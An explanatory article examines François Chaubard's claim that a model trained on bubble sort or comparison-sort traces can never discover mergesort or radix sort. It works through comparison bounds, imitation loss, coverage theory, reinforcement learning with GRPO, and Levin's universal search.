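# Can a model trained on traces of known algorithms discover different ones, such as mergesort or radix sort?

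## The claim, and the sorting algorithms it is about

A sorting algorithm is a step-by-step method for putting a list of items in order. There are dozens, and they differ greatly in how much work they take. Because they are short, exact and thoroughly understood, they are convenient for testing whether a neural network trained to copy the recorded steps of one algorithm can come to use another it was never shown.

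In a May 2026 post on X, François Chaubard claimed that a model trained on traces of bubble sort, a slow sorting algorithm, will never discover mergesort, a fast one, however long it gets to think. A trace, or execution trace, is the record of every step an algorithm takes on one input, from start to result. Chaubard also claimed that a model trained on traces of every comparison sort will never discover radix sort. Comparison sorts order items only by checking which of two is larger, while radix sort uses the digits of the numbers.

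According to his website, Chaubard is a doctoral student at Stanford who previously founded and led Focal Systems, a company that builds AI for shops. Taggar (2025), in *Meet YC's Newest Visiting Partners*, introduced him as an AI researcher and technology entrepreneur when he became a visiting partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator. On his website, he calls transformers (the network design behind today's language models), trained in the standard way, "perhaps" a sufficient path to general intelligence, but wildly inefficient compared with a brain that runs on 100 watts. He is looking for a different way to train networks. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the title of his October 2024 blog post, *Proving Vanilla SGD just memorizes*, is consistent with the sorting claim.

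### Three ways to sort eight numbers

Lecture notes on sorting from Loyola Marymount University (LMU) use the list 20 54 16 36 99 11 74 88 as their running example.

Bubble sort walks along the list from left to right, compares each number with its right-hand neighbour, and swaps the two if they are in the wrong order. Here is the trace of one walk, with the list as it stands after each step:

```
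compare 20 54   keep   20 54 16 36 99 11 74 88
compare 54 16   swap   20 16 54 36 99 11 74 88
compare 54 36   swap   20 16 36 54 99 11 74 88
compare 54 99   keep   20 16 36 54 99 11 74 88
compare 99 11   swap   20 16 36 54 11 99 74 88
compare 99 74   swap   20 16 36 54 11 74 99 88
compare 99 88   swap   20 16 36 54 11 74 88 99
```

The largest number, 99, is now in its final place at the far end. Each later walk can stop one place earlier than the one before. The small number 11 moves only one place to the left per walk, so the list is not in order until the fifth walk.

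Mergesort rests on the observation that two lists already in order are easy to combine: compare their front numbers, take the smaller, repeat. The algorithm splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the results. Single numbers count as sorted, so the merging starts from them:

```
start            20 | 54 | 16 | 36 | 99 | 11 | 74 | 88
pairs            20 54 | 16 36 | 11 99 | 74 88
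fours            16 20 36 54 | 11 74 88 99
last merge:
  compare 16 11   write 11
  compare 16 74   write 16
  compare 20 74   write 20
  compare 36 74   write 36
  compare 54 74   write 54
  copy the rest   74 88 99
```

(A literal recursive implementation sorts the left half before it touches the right, so a full trace would have the same merges in a slightly different order.) Like bubble sort, mergesort gets all its information about the numbers by checking which of two is larger. But it compares numbers that are not neighbours and writes its output to a second, scratch list, neither of which ever happens in a bubble sort trace.

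Radix sort never asks the question at all. It drops each number into a bucket according to its last digit, reads the buckets back in order, and then does the same with the digit before:

```
by last digit    0: 20   1: 11   4: 54 74   6: 16 36   8: 88   9: 99
read back        20 11 54 74 16 36 88 99
by first digit   1: 11 16   2: 20   3: 36   5: 54   7: 74   8: 88   9: 99
read back        11 16 20 36 54 74 88 99
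```

Radix sort works because each bucket keeps its numbers in the order they arrived. When 11 and 16 go into bucket 1 during the later pass, 11 is already in front because the pass on last digits put it there. Radix sort is less general than a comparison sort, which needs only a way to tell which of two items goes first. According to the LMU notes, radix sort works only when the items are strings of symbols (digits, bits, letters) and the symbols themselves have an order.

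Radix sort is the older of the two fast methods. It dates to Herman Hollerith's work on punched-card tabulating machines in 1887. Later card sorters did mechanically what the trace above shows, reading one column of each card and dropping the card in the matching pocket. John von Neumann devised mergesort in 1945.

### What they cost, and the floor under comparison sorts

The usual way to compare comparison sorts is to count comparisons. For bubble sort on eight numbers, the walks take 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 comparisons, which makes 28; for n numbers the sum is n(n−1)/2. On this list, bubble sort compares 16 with 20 five times and never compares 20 with 99, so the complaint in the LMU notes that the plain version "examines every pair of elements" is not literally true, although the total does equal the number of pairs. The standard fix is to stop after a walk without a swap, which saves one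 comparison here.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that bubble sort has "nothing to recommend it, except a catchy name" and some interesting theory. Computer Things' *When would you ever want bubblesort?* quotes him, then argues for using it on very small arrays. Any advantage there would have to come from low overhead, because bubble sort makes as many comparisons as mergesort's worst case for up to three items, and more for four or more.

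In mergesort, merging two lists with m numbers between them takes at most m−1 comparisons, because the last number needs none. Sorting eight numbers takes four merges of at most 1 comparison each, two of at most 3 and one of at most 7, for a maximum of 17 comparisons. In general, the worst case for n numbers is n⌈log₂ n⌉ − 2^⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 comparisons, where log₂ n is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to n, and the brackets round up. The list above takes only 15.

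How much better could a comparison sort do? There is a floor, and the proof is short enough to give whole.

Suppose the n numbers are all different. They can arrive in n! orders (n factorial, n × (n−1) × … × 1), and each order needs a different rearrangement to sort it. A comparison sort gets information about the order only from comparisons, each of which has two possible results. If it makes at most k comparisons, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of results, so it can produce at most 2^k different rearrangements. Sorting every possible input requires n! rearrangements, so 2^k must be at least n!, and k must be at least log₂(n!).

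Eight numbers can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 ways. Fifteen comparisons can produce only 32,768 different series of answers, too few to distinguish every arrangement, while sixteen can produce 65,536. So every comparison sort needs at least 16 comparisons on at least one arrangement of eight numbers. Mergesort could sort the example with 15 because this minimum applies to the worst case, and some arrangements need fewer.

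| Number of comparisons | 8 numbers | 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort (no early stop) | 28 | 499,500 |
| Mergesort, worst case | 17 | 8,977 |
| Floor for any comparison sort, worst case | 16 | 8,530 |

On a thousand numbers, bubble sort makes more than fifty times as many comparisons as mergesort, which comes within about 5 per cent of the minimum for any comparison sort. That minimum is log₂(n!) for n numbers in the worst case. The larger half of the factors in n! are each at least n/2, so n! is at least (n/2)^(n/2), and the minimum grows roughly as n log n. Mergesort's comparisons grow at the same rate, but bubble sort's grow as n², so the gap between them widens as the list gets longer.

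In 1950 the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus conjectured that the figures in the mergesort row were the fewest comparisons possible. In 1959 L. R. Ford and Selmer Johnson disproved this with a different comparison sort, which sorts eight numbers in 16 comparisons. The set of all comparison sorts is therefore larger than the list in any textbook, and a model trained on every one known in 1958 would still have had a new comparison sort to find.

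Radix sort can beat the lower bound because the proof assumes that all information about the numbers comes from questions with two possible answers. Radix sort instead reads a decimal digit, which has ten possible values, and uses it as the address of a bucket, so the machine can act on the digit in one step. It reads 16 digits to sort the eight numbers and 3,000 to sort a thousand three-digit numbers, without making any comparisons.

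The counting argument still applies to radix sort, but a digit lookup has ten possible results where a comparison has two. Sorting a thousand different numbers therefore takes at least 2,568 digit lookups, which is not far below radix sort's 3,000. Longer lists of different numbers also need longer numbers, so the number of passes grows with the list. Radix sort's work is strictly proportional to the length of the list only when the number of digits stays fixed. It gets more information per step by reading digits, which no comparison sort does.

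The theorem applies only to algorithms that sort by comparing elements. A model that has learned only to make comparisons therefore needs at least 8,530 of them in the worst case to sort a thousand numbers. But the theorem doesn't show whether training on comparison sorts confines a model to comparisons, so it doesn't prove Chaubard right about radix sort.

### The same function, a different procedure

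All three traces end with the same line because the three algorithms compute the same function, which maps each list to its sorted version. They use different procedures, but checking only the final line cannot distinguish them.

The difference can be subtler than the one between bubble sort and radix sort. Consider a program that compares the number in the first position with every later number in turn, swapping whenever the later one is smaller, and then does the same from the second position, the third and so on. According to the University of Leicester's *Why everybody misremembered bubble sort??*, more than half of people, judging by reactions on Twitter, take this for bubble sort. It makes 28 comparisons on eight numbers, as bubble sort does, and returns the same result. But after seven comparisons on the example list it has reached

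```
11 54 20 36 99 16 74 88
```

with the smallest number at the front, where bubble sort had the largest at the back. Neither the output nor the comparison count separates the two. The steps do.

Chaubard's claim is about the procedure a model follows. If a model trained on bubble sort traces correctly sorts every list it is given, including lists ten times longer than any it saw in training, this does not refute the claim, because the model may simply be running bubble sort for longer. Counterevidence would have to show the model taking steps that belong to another algorithm. When a network outputs only its final answer, identifying its steps is a research problem in its own right.

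### Imitation, thinking longer, and reward

Imitation means training a model to predict the next step in recorded traces. The model sees a trace up to some point, say "compare 54 16", and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the recorded continuation ("swap") more probable. Over millions of steps, the model comes to behave like its teacher, the algorithm that produced the traces. Training does not count comparisons, so if a model switched to merging after the fourth line of a bubble sort trace, it would sort more efficiently but predict the trace worse, and training would make the switch less probable. In the limit, the model assigns almost no probability to steps its teacher would not take, which is the intuition behind Chaubard's "never".

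Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses when it answers, while its parameters stay fixed. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best. OpenAI's o1 did much to popularise this approach. Sequoia Capital, which interviewed some of the researchers on its podcast, described o1 as reasoning better by thinking longer.

The obvious way for a model that has learned bubble sort to use extra thinking is to make more passes through the list. If each line of a trace takes ten tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), bubble sort needs about five million tokens to sort a thousand numbers, while mergesort needs about ninety thousand. With a large enough token budget, the model can finish the sort using bubble sort. To discover mergesort, it would have to produce mergesort's steps at least occasionally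 among its attempts, and something would have to detect when it did.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes its own attempts at a task, an automatic check scores each result, and training changes the model's parameters to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Sorting suits this method well because a program can check the output in one pass, confirming that no number is smaller than the one before it and that none is missing. Training doesn't require a record of a teacher's steps, so the model is free to depart from them.

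A model that is free to use a different algorithm is not necessarily rewarded for doing so. If the reward is one point for a correctly sorted list, a model that runs bubble sort without mistakes already gets full marks, and switching algorithms can't raise its score. If the reward also subtracts a hundredth of a point per comparison, bubble sort earns 0.72 on eight numbers, while mergesort earns at least 0.83. The design of the reward therefore determines whether training favours one algorithm over the other. Even then, the model can learn from the difference only if its attempts vary enough to earn different scores.

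### Three questions inside the claim

"A model trained on traces will never find another algorithm" can mean several things, and they could easily have different answers.

In its narrow form, the claim is only about imitation. Someone trains a network from scratch on bubble sort traces and nothing else, gives it a list, and looks at which steps it takes. The claim is most plausible in this setting, and small experiments can test it most cleanly here because the experimenters know everything the network has seen. Giving the network more time to compute extends the setting somewhat but adds no new training signal.

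Training that adds search or reward after imitation is a separate case. The traces then serve as a starting point, and the later training pursues another goal, such as a correct result or a low comparison count. A finding that imitation alone yields only the algorithms in the traces would not show what this later training can produce. Likewise, if a network reaches a faster algorithm after a million scored attempts, that does not show that the traces contained it. Chaubard's phrase "however long it thinks" covers extra computation with fixed parameters. Reward changes the parameters, so it needs a separate argument.

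Taken literally, the sorting example is nearly useless as a test of the large language models in common use, because their training text includes most published algorithms. In March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published a web page of animated sorting algorithms built by the AI model Claude. He had asked for "the most common sorting algorithms" without naming any, and Claude produced bubble sort, mergesort and four others at once. Claude was recalling known algorithms, so the result doesn't show whether it could have got from bubble sort to mergesort on its own.

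Even recall can be hard to identify. When Willison asked for Timsort, the more elaborate method that Python uses, Claude consulted Python's source code and produced code labelled Timsort. Another model, GPT-5.4, reviewed that code and judged it to be a simplified adaptive mergesort inspired by Timsort. Whoever tests the claim therefore has to check an algorithm's steps, not just its name. If the model was trained on nearly everything published, a fair test also needs either an algorithm that nobody had published or a model from which someone has successfully removed a known one.

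## The view that a model stays among the procedures it was shown

The argument for Chaubard's "never" is based on what imitation training minimises and does not depend on any particular weakness of neural networks. Imitation training minimises the sum of −log p(step | state) over all the steps in the recorded traces. The state is the model's whole input when it chooses a step, which here is the current list and the place the current walk has reached. The step is what the teacher did next, and p is the probability the model gave to that step. With natural logarithms, a step at probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, a step at 0.5 adds 0.69, and a step at 0.01 adds 4.6.

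Bubble sort always takes the same step in the same state, so the sum can reach zero, but only if the model assigns probability 1 to every recorded step. A model at that minimum takes the same step as bubble sort in every state in the traces.

If the traces come from many comparison sorts, different steps can follow the same state. The model's average loss then has two parts. One is the unpredictability of the next step in the traces, which the model can't change. The other is the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the traces (the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence), which is zero only when the two are equal. So the best imitator follows each algorithm in proportion to how often it appears in the traces. Comparison sorts never read digits, so that step never appears in the traces, and the best imitator gives it probability zero in every state they contain.

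Real training stops short of the minimum. The model computes a score for each possible step and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The downward push on an unrecorded step's score equals that step's current probability, so it weakens as the probability falls but never reverses. In the simplest case, a single state with its own adjustable scores, the probability of an unrecorded step falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates. Some probability always remains, and the question is whether sampling can use it to produce a different algorithm.

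### The arithmetic of rare steps

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model has to make ten choices its teacher would never have made to run a faster algorithm, and that after imitation training it makes each one with probability 0.01. The probability that it makes all ten in one attempt is 0.01^10, or 10^−20.

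| Departures needed, each at 0.01 | Probability per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−2 | 69 |
| 2 | 10^−4 | 6,931 |
| 5 | 10^−10 | 7 billion |
| 10 | 10^−20 | 7 × 10^19 |

At a billion attempts per second, 10^20 attempts would take about 3,200 years. Each further departure multiplies the number of attempts needed by a hundred, while doubling the computing power only doubles the number of attempts that can be made. Ten departures is also a low figure for mergesort, which writes a number to its scratch list 24 times when it sorts eight numbers, a step that bubble sort never takes.

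The weak point is the assumption that the tenth departure is as improbable as the first. If the first has probability 0.01 but each of the other nine has probability 0.5, because one merging step makes the next more natural, an attempt succeeds about once in 51,200 tries, an easily achievable number. Longer reasoning raises the same difficulty, since a model that can read its own earlier steps is not making independent attempts, and a lucky start may change what follows. Chaubard's claim requires such effects to be small, which the arithmetic alone can't establish.

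### When every attempt earns the same score

Reinforcement learning might take a model beyond the procedures it was shown, because it can make a rare success more probable, but the model must first produce that success. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Attempts that score above the average become more probable, and those below it become less probable.

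If one of 16 attempts succeeds, the success gets a weight of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If none succeeds, every score equals the average, so all 16 weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. At a success probability of p = 10^−20, the chance of even one success in a million groups of 16 is about one in six trillion.

The result is the same when all 16 succeed, which happens if the model runs bubble sort without errors and the reward depends only on whether the list is sorted.

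*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) extends the calculation from whole attempts to any feature of an attempt, such as a particular shortcut. If n of G attempts succeed, and the shortcut occurs in a of the successes and b of the failures, the push on the shortcut is proportional to a(G − n) − bn. The push is positive when the shortcut is more common among successes than among failures, and zero when n is 0 or G.

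In practice, this kind of training can make a model worse. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), when correct answers start out improbable, training tends to reinforce the model's most probable answers, whether or not they are right. Because probabilities sum to one, raising these lowers the rest, so the correct answers tend to become even less likely.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) study on-policy training, in which a model learns only from its own samples. They prove that if the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) gives a correct answer zero probability, the trained model does too. Such an answer never appears in a sample, so it never earns a reward and no update raises its probability. The trained model therefore can't solve a problem, even with unlimited attempts, if the base model gives zero probability to every correct answer.

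The same work contains a second result that I find more damaging to the hope for mergesort.

Many training recipes subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from the base model. Wu and colleagues show that if the reward is one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If the base model sorts correctly half the time, that factor is at most 2. The probability of mergesort could then rise from 10^−20 to 2 × 10^−20, but its ratio to the probability of bubble sort would stay the same.

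If the reward also subtracts a hundredth of a point per comparison, mergesort scores at least 0.11 points more than bubble sort on eight numbers. The best policy then multiplies mergesort's odds against bubble sort by e^(0.11/w), where w is the weight on the KL penalty. If those odds start at 1 to 10^20, w has to be below about 0.0024 for mergesort to catch up. Without the KL penalty, the best policy is the sort that uses the fewest comparisons, whatever its starting probability, and the only remaining obstacle is finding it.

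This reasoning treats each problem separately, but in real training the model uses the same parameters for all of them, so successes on easy problems change its behaviour on hard ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small transformer on chains of symbol rewriting and tested it on problems at five levels of difficulty. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the problems at the top two levels in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning on a mixture of the three lower levels, it could solve problems at the top two within 16 attempts. A base model's failure on a hard problem therefore doesn't rule out that it could solve the problem after training on easier ones.

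### The theory of coverage

Coverage is how much probability a model gives to good answers, and two theoretical papers from 2025 work out what depends on it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient:

C = the largest value, over all problems x and answers y, of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Here π_ref is the base model and π* is the best policy under a penalty for diverging from it. Informally, C is the number of answers one must sample from the base model to get a good one. If the best policy nearly always ran mergesort and the base model did so with probability 10^−20, C would be about 10^20.

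Their main lower bound separates two costs that are easy to run together, the number of answers that someone has to score and the number that the model has to generate. Good coverage isn't necessary to keep the first number small, because methods that deliberately seek out informative answers can manage with few scores. The second number is another matter. Unless a method scores at least an eighth of all possible answers, there are problems on which it must generate a number of samples at least proportional to

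min { e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C }

where β is the weight of the penalty and d the number of adjustable parameters. When d is large and β small, C is what counts. The proof hides a single good answer among a great many. A learner can search blindly through parameter settings until one of them favours the hidden answer, which takes time exponential in d, or it can keep sampling from the base model until the answer appears, which takes about C draws.

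The theorem applies to a simplified model (a softmax over fixed features) and a learner that gets information about an answer only by sampling it. It would not cover a system that could reason about answers it had never generated. Foster and colleagues also found that a learner can use fewer tries by returning to intermediate states and exploring from there, if the best policy can itself be written as a step-by-step model of the same simple kind. The number of tries then depends on the coverage of single steps instead of whole answers. In the example with ten departures, that would mean roughly a hundred tries for each, or a thousand in all, instead of 10^20. But the learner needs feedback after each departure on whether it was a good one, and a check of the finished list can't provide that.

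Where does coverage come from in the first place? Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, whose authors also include Foster, trace it to imitation. They use a finer measure, the coverage profile:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = the probability, for a problem x and an answer y drawn from π, that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

The profile is the share of a target's answers that the model π̂ produces at least N times less often than the target does, so lower is better. A low value is provably necessary and sufficient for success when one draws about N answers and keeps the best. If the target is mergesort and the model gives each mergesort trace a probability of 10^−20, the profile is 1, the worst possible value, for every N up to 10^20.

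Their main theorem is that training on next-step prediction lowers the coverage profile faster than it lowers the prediction error. In one simple class of models, the KL divergence can grow in proportion to the length of the answer, while the bound on the coverage profile hardly depends on length. A model can therefore be poor at predicting very long traces as a whole and still produce good ones often enough for sampling to find them.

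However, the model covers what is in its training data. Chen and colleagues write that there is "little hope" of good coverage on a task unless the data already have it, and their theorem assumes that the data do. They also describe how rare material drops out. Suppose that one trace in a million comes from mergesort and that the training set holds 100,000 traces. Nine times out of ten, the set will contain no mergesort. In their simplest example, where an answer has only two possible values, the best fit to data missing one value gives that value a probability of exactly zero, and average coverage barely worsens. In a graph-reasoning task, they also found that coverage sometimes got worse while prediction kept improving.

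### How literally to take "never"

Taken literally, the claim that a model stays among the procedures it was shown is false, because a softmax never outputs an exact zero. If the model's vocabulary can express a complete run of mergesort or radix sort, that run has some positive probability, and the model would eventually produce it given unlimited attempts. For the same reason, no ordinary language model satisfies the support theorem's premise of zero probability. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and introduce a threshold ε instead. They describe correct answers with a probability below ε as "effectively invisible to the training algorithm under finite sampling".

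That changes the question from whether success is possible in principle to whether it is likely enough to happen with the available compute, which is harder to determine. If 8,192 attempts at a problem all fail, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. The true rate could still be 1 in 10,000 or 10^−20, and these have very different implications for what further training could do.

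Common sampling settings can also reduce the probability of a departure to exactly zero again. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable next tokens, as many as it takes for their probabilities to total at least p, and discards the rest. Wu and colleagues used p = 0.95 in their evaluations. At that setting, if a model gives a probability of 0.99 to a single token that continues bubble sort, only that token is kept, and a departure with a probability of 0.01 can't occur however many attempts the model makes. This limit comes from the sampling setting, which anyone can change.

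A deeper gap in the argument is that it doesn't cover states missing from the traces. The imitation sum includes only recorded states, so minimising it determines the model's behaviour only in those states. In bubble sort, the number that the walk is carrying is always the largest it has met so far, so the traces never contain a state in which a larger number lies behind it. They never contain a half-filled scratch list either. Two networks can both reproduce every trace perfectly and still behave quite differently in such states. Which of them training produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network design and training method to settle on some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

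Someone who argues that a model never leaves the procedures it was shown can't claim that the training optimum is bubble sort in states bubble sort never visits. But a list made of two sorted halves, the state in which mergesort would begin its last merge, is an ordinary input for bubble sort, and the traces may well record that the next step is to compare the first two neighbours. To reach a state the traces don't cover, the model must usually take an improbable step first, or the experimenter must put it there, for instance by giving it a longer list than any in training. What the network does next has to be found by experiment, as with sorters trained from scratch.

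### Starting from the rules instead of examples

People who hold this view generally still allow that machines could discover algorithms, and they propose a more general search that relies less on human examples. Their usual example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go in 2017. It began with the rules and random play, whereas DeepMind's earlier Go program, AlphaGo, had begun by imitating human experts.

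In each position, AlphaZero's network assigns a probability to every legal move and estimates who will win. A tree search uses both to explore a few hundred continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network alone would choose. Training then adjusts the network to better match the search's choices and the results of the games, and the improved network guides the next search. A little random noise at the start of each search means that it sometimes explores moves it would otherwise neglect.

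This avoids several of the obstacles above. The rules determine what the program can try, and no teacher has pushed the probability of any legal move towards zero. Every game that isn't drawn has a winner and a loser, so the players' results differ even when both play badly. The estimate of who will win also gives feedback after each move, as the more efficient route in Foster and colleagues' theory requires.

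To apply this to sorting, which has no opponent, the designer needs a graded score such as the number of comparisons. The designer also has to list the legal moves, and a list that leaves out reading a digit rules out radix sort as firmly as any set of traces. Starting without a teacher is not enough by itself. With ten legal moves at each point, random play makes ten particular moves in a row once in 10^10 attempts, so the search and the estimates have to guide the model towards useful sequences.

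Random guessing is a far worse starting point for language. A model that picked at random from 100,000 tokens would produce a particular line of twenty tokens once in 10^100 tries. Imitation narrows what a model will try, but it also enables the model to write something worth scoring. This may be why language model researchers tend to propose combining imitation with exploration. Wu and colleagues suggest explicit exploration, or hybrid methods that place some probability on neglected solutions. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's weights move along nearly straight lines during reinforcement learning, and takes this as evidence that current methods mostly amplify reasoning paths established early in training. It suggests combining exploration with selective amplification and memory.

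### The dispute over "out-of-distribution"

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made a broader version of this argument in 2026, that language models in general are good at interpolating between things they have seen and poor at going beyond their training distribution. The reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton and the neural network researcher Yann LeCun have voiced related doubts, on somewhat different grounds.

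Critics answer that no sharp line divides what is inside the distribution from what is outside. If the distribution contains only the exact examples seen in training, nearly everything is outside it. A thousand different numbers can be ordered in about 4 × 10^2567 ways, so a random test list almost certainly did not appear in training, yet nobody would call sorting it extrapolation. If the distribution also includes whatever one can make by recombining existing texts, it is hard to name anything outside it, since even mergesort recombines comparing, splitting and copying. The critics' strongest objection is that attributing a failure to the model having left its distribution explains nothing unless one can tell in advance which tasks will fail.

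For sorting, at least, we can be more precise by saying how a case is new. A longer list differs from the training examples only in length, but merging is a new procedure even when the list itself appeared in training.

Howard's side can also keep the argument without a sharp line between near and far procedures. The coverage arithmetic needs only degrees of distance. A procedure with probability 10^−4 is near, one with probability 10^−20 is far, and the number of samples needed to reach a procedure grows with its distance. This version makes predictions, at least for a small model whose probabilities an experimenter can measure before sampling.

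Critics also reply that people rarely leap far beyond what they know either. Most inventions combine a few existing ideas, and each published invention gives the next inventor more to build on. A model with fixed parameters can build on its own ideas only within a single session, but a model that trains on its successes retains them, so the probabilities in the table above change after each success.

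## The view that search and reward can lead to new procedures

Critics of Chaubard's claim that such a model will "never" discover a different algorithm treat imitation as a starting point. It gives the model a procedure that works, and a reward for using less computation then favours any change that makes the procedure more efficient. They argue that a series of small changes could lead to mergesort, without a single leap of probability 10^−20, provided that each change saves more computation than it adds and that training makes it habitual before the next one occurs.

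### From bubble sort to mergesort, one split at a time

Bubble sort without the early stop always makes 499,500 comparisons on a list of a thousand numbers. In one attempt, the model could instead bubble-sort the first 500 numbers, then the last 500, and merge the two results. Each half would take 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 comparisons, so the two halves would take 249,500. The merge would add at most 999, for a total of at most 250,499, about half as many as bubble-sorting the whole list.

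The same trick works on each half, then on each quarter, and so on down:

| Pieces sorted by bubble sort | Comparisons, at most | Saved by the latest split, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499,500 | |
| 2 | 250,499 | 249,001 |
| 4 | 126,497 | 124,002 |
| 8 | 64,993 | 61,504 |
| 16 | 34,737 | 30,256 |
| 32 | 20,097 | 14,640 |
| 64 | 13,257 | 6,840 |
| 128 | 10,289 | 2,968 |
| 256 | 9,209 | 1,080 |
| 512 | 8,977 | 232 |

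After the ninth split, every piece holds one or two numbers. Bubble-sorting a pair takes one comparison, and so does merging two single numbers, so the procedure has become mergesort, with a worst case of 8,977 comparisons.

Splitting a piece of m numbers (m even) replaces m(m−1)/2 comparisons with at most m(m−2)/4 + m − 1, which saves at least (m/2 − 1)². That is never negative, and the result is almost identical for odd m, so no split raises the count. The saving holds on every list because plain bubble sort makes the same number of comparisons whatever order the numbers are in.

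All ten versions return a correctly sorted list. The efficient route in Foster and colleagues' theory requires feedback after each departure from the teacher. Here each departure is a complete sort, so it can be graded by checking the finished list and counting the comparisons.

Under GRPO, the size of the saving hardly matters when all the other attempts tie. If fifteen attempts at the same list run the current version and a sixteenth makes the next split, the sixteenth gets a weight of +3.87 whether it saves 249,001 comparisons or 232, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. If the other fifteen vary by hundreds of comparisons for unrelated reasons, the savings from the last few splits are too small to stand out.

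The path depends on things that bubble sort traces don't contain. The model needs an operation that merges two sorted lists, or the parts to build one. It also needs a way to run a procedure on part of a list. *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (Li, Gimeno and colleagues, 2020) gave its learned sorters a function-call instruction for this. The reward also has to depend on the number of steps, because checking only the result gives all ten versions the same score.

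### Changing a program instead of a trace

Written as a program, the path is much shorter than nine splits. The first split looks like this:

```
sort(list):
  bubble(left half)
  bubble(right half)
  merge the two halves
```

Replacing "bubble" with "sort" in the two middle lines and adding a line that returns a single number unchanged turns the program into mergesort. The program then splits each half by calling itself, for lists of any length.

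The same change is much larger in a trace. On a thousand numbers, mergesort writes a number to its scratch list 9,976 times. If an imitator of bubble sort chose each write independently with probability 0.01, the whole trace would have probability 10^−19,952. Writing the mergesort program takes only a handful of unlikely choices, and the program then produces every write. Changing one line alters every trace, so two procedures with similar programs can have very different traces.

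A neural network falls between the two. Its parameters play a role similar to lines of code, because one update changes its behaviour on every list, but sampling from it explores one trace at a time. A language model that writes a sorting program, instead of carrying out the sort step by step, explores programs directly.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, gave an early demonstration with the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks. He reports in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that planning programs that search over moves tended to fail beyond 15 disks. His system instead searched over programs, and it found a ten-instruction program that solved every case up to 30 disks.

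### Levin's universal search

Schmidhuber's system builds on a method by the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin. Levin (1973) stated in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* that a single algorithm can solve any problem with checkable answers almost as fast as the best algorithm for that problem, apart from a constant factor. The algorithm runs every possible program and gives the short ones more time.

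The search runs in rounds, and its time limit T doubles each round. In each round, a program of l bits may run for T/2^l steps. The search checks each output and stops at the first correct answer. If some program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check, it finishes once T reaches 2^l × t. No program's encoding is the beginning of another's, so the shares 1/2^l add up to at most one. A round therefore takes at most T steps, and all the rounds together take less than 4 × 2^l × t steps.

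Universal search would find mergesort or radix sort without seeing any traces, provided the language can express the algorithm and the search runs long enough. The difficulty is the factor 2^l, where l is the program's length in bits. Schmidhuber quotes Levin on such constants: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." Suppose a language has 64 instructions, so each takes six bits, and mergesort needs eight instructions. Then 2^l is 2^48, or about 280 trillion, and each further instruction multiplies it by 64.

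The search also might not stop at mergesort. Bubble sort gives correct answers too, and the search stops at whichever program has the smaller 2^l × t. On a thousand numbers, counting only comparisons, bubble sort takes 56 times as long, which makes up for 5.8 extra bits in mergesort's program. If bubble sort is even one six-bit instruction shorter, the search stops at bubble sort. On a million numbers, bubble sort takes about 26,000 times as long, enough to make up for two extra instructions in mergesort. Longer lists therefore push the search towards faster algorithms without a separate reward for speed.

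A trained model can reduce the huge factor by putting likely programs first. The searcher replaces the share 1/2^l with the probability P that the model assigns to the program, and the search time becomes roughly t/P. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, develop this into a theory of what learning contributes when a checker is available. A solver with a checker can always find the answer by brute force, so training can only save time. If training multiplies the probability of the solution by 2^Δ, the search gets 2^Δ times faster. The search is about a thousand times faster when Δ is 10 bits, and about a million times faster when Δ is 20 bits.

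By the same formula, imitation can also slow the search. If imitating bubble sort lowers the probability of a merge instruction from 1 in 64 to 1 in 10,000, mergesort takes about 156 times as long to find as it would with no training.

Achille and Soatto also prove that the saving, in bits, can't exceed the length of the shortest program that generates the training data. Their theorem covers solutions that come from the same source as the data, but the reasoning carries over to this case. Apart from the random lists, bubble sort traces contain no information beyond the few lines of bubble sort itself, so a billion traces can't help the search for mergesort more than those few lines could. The limit is much higher for a large and varied collection of programs. The critics therefore consider a model that has seen many kinds of procedure the best starting point, and a model trained on a single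 algorithm close to the worst.

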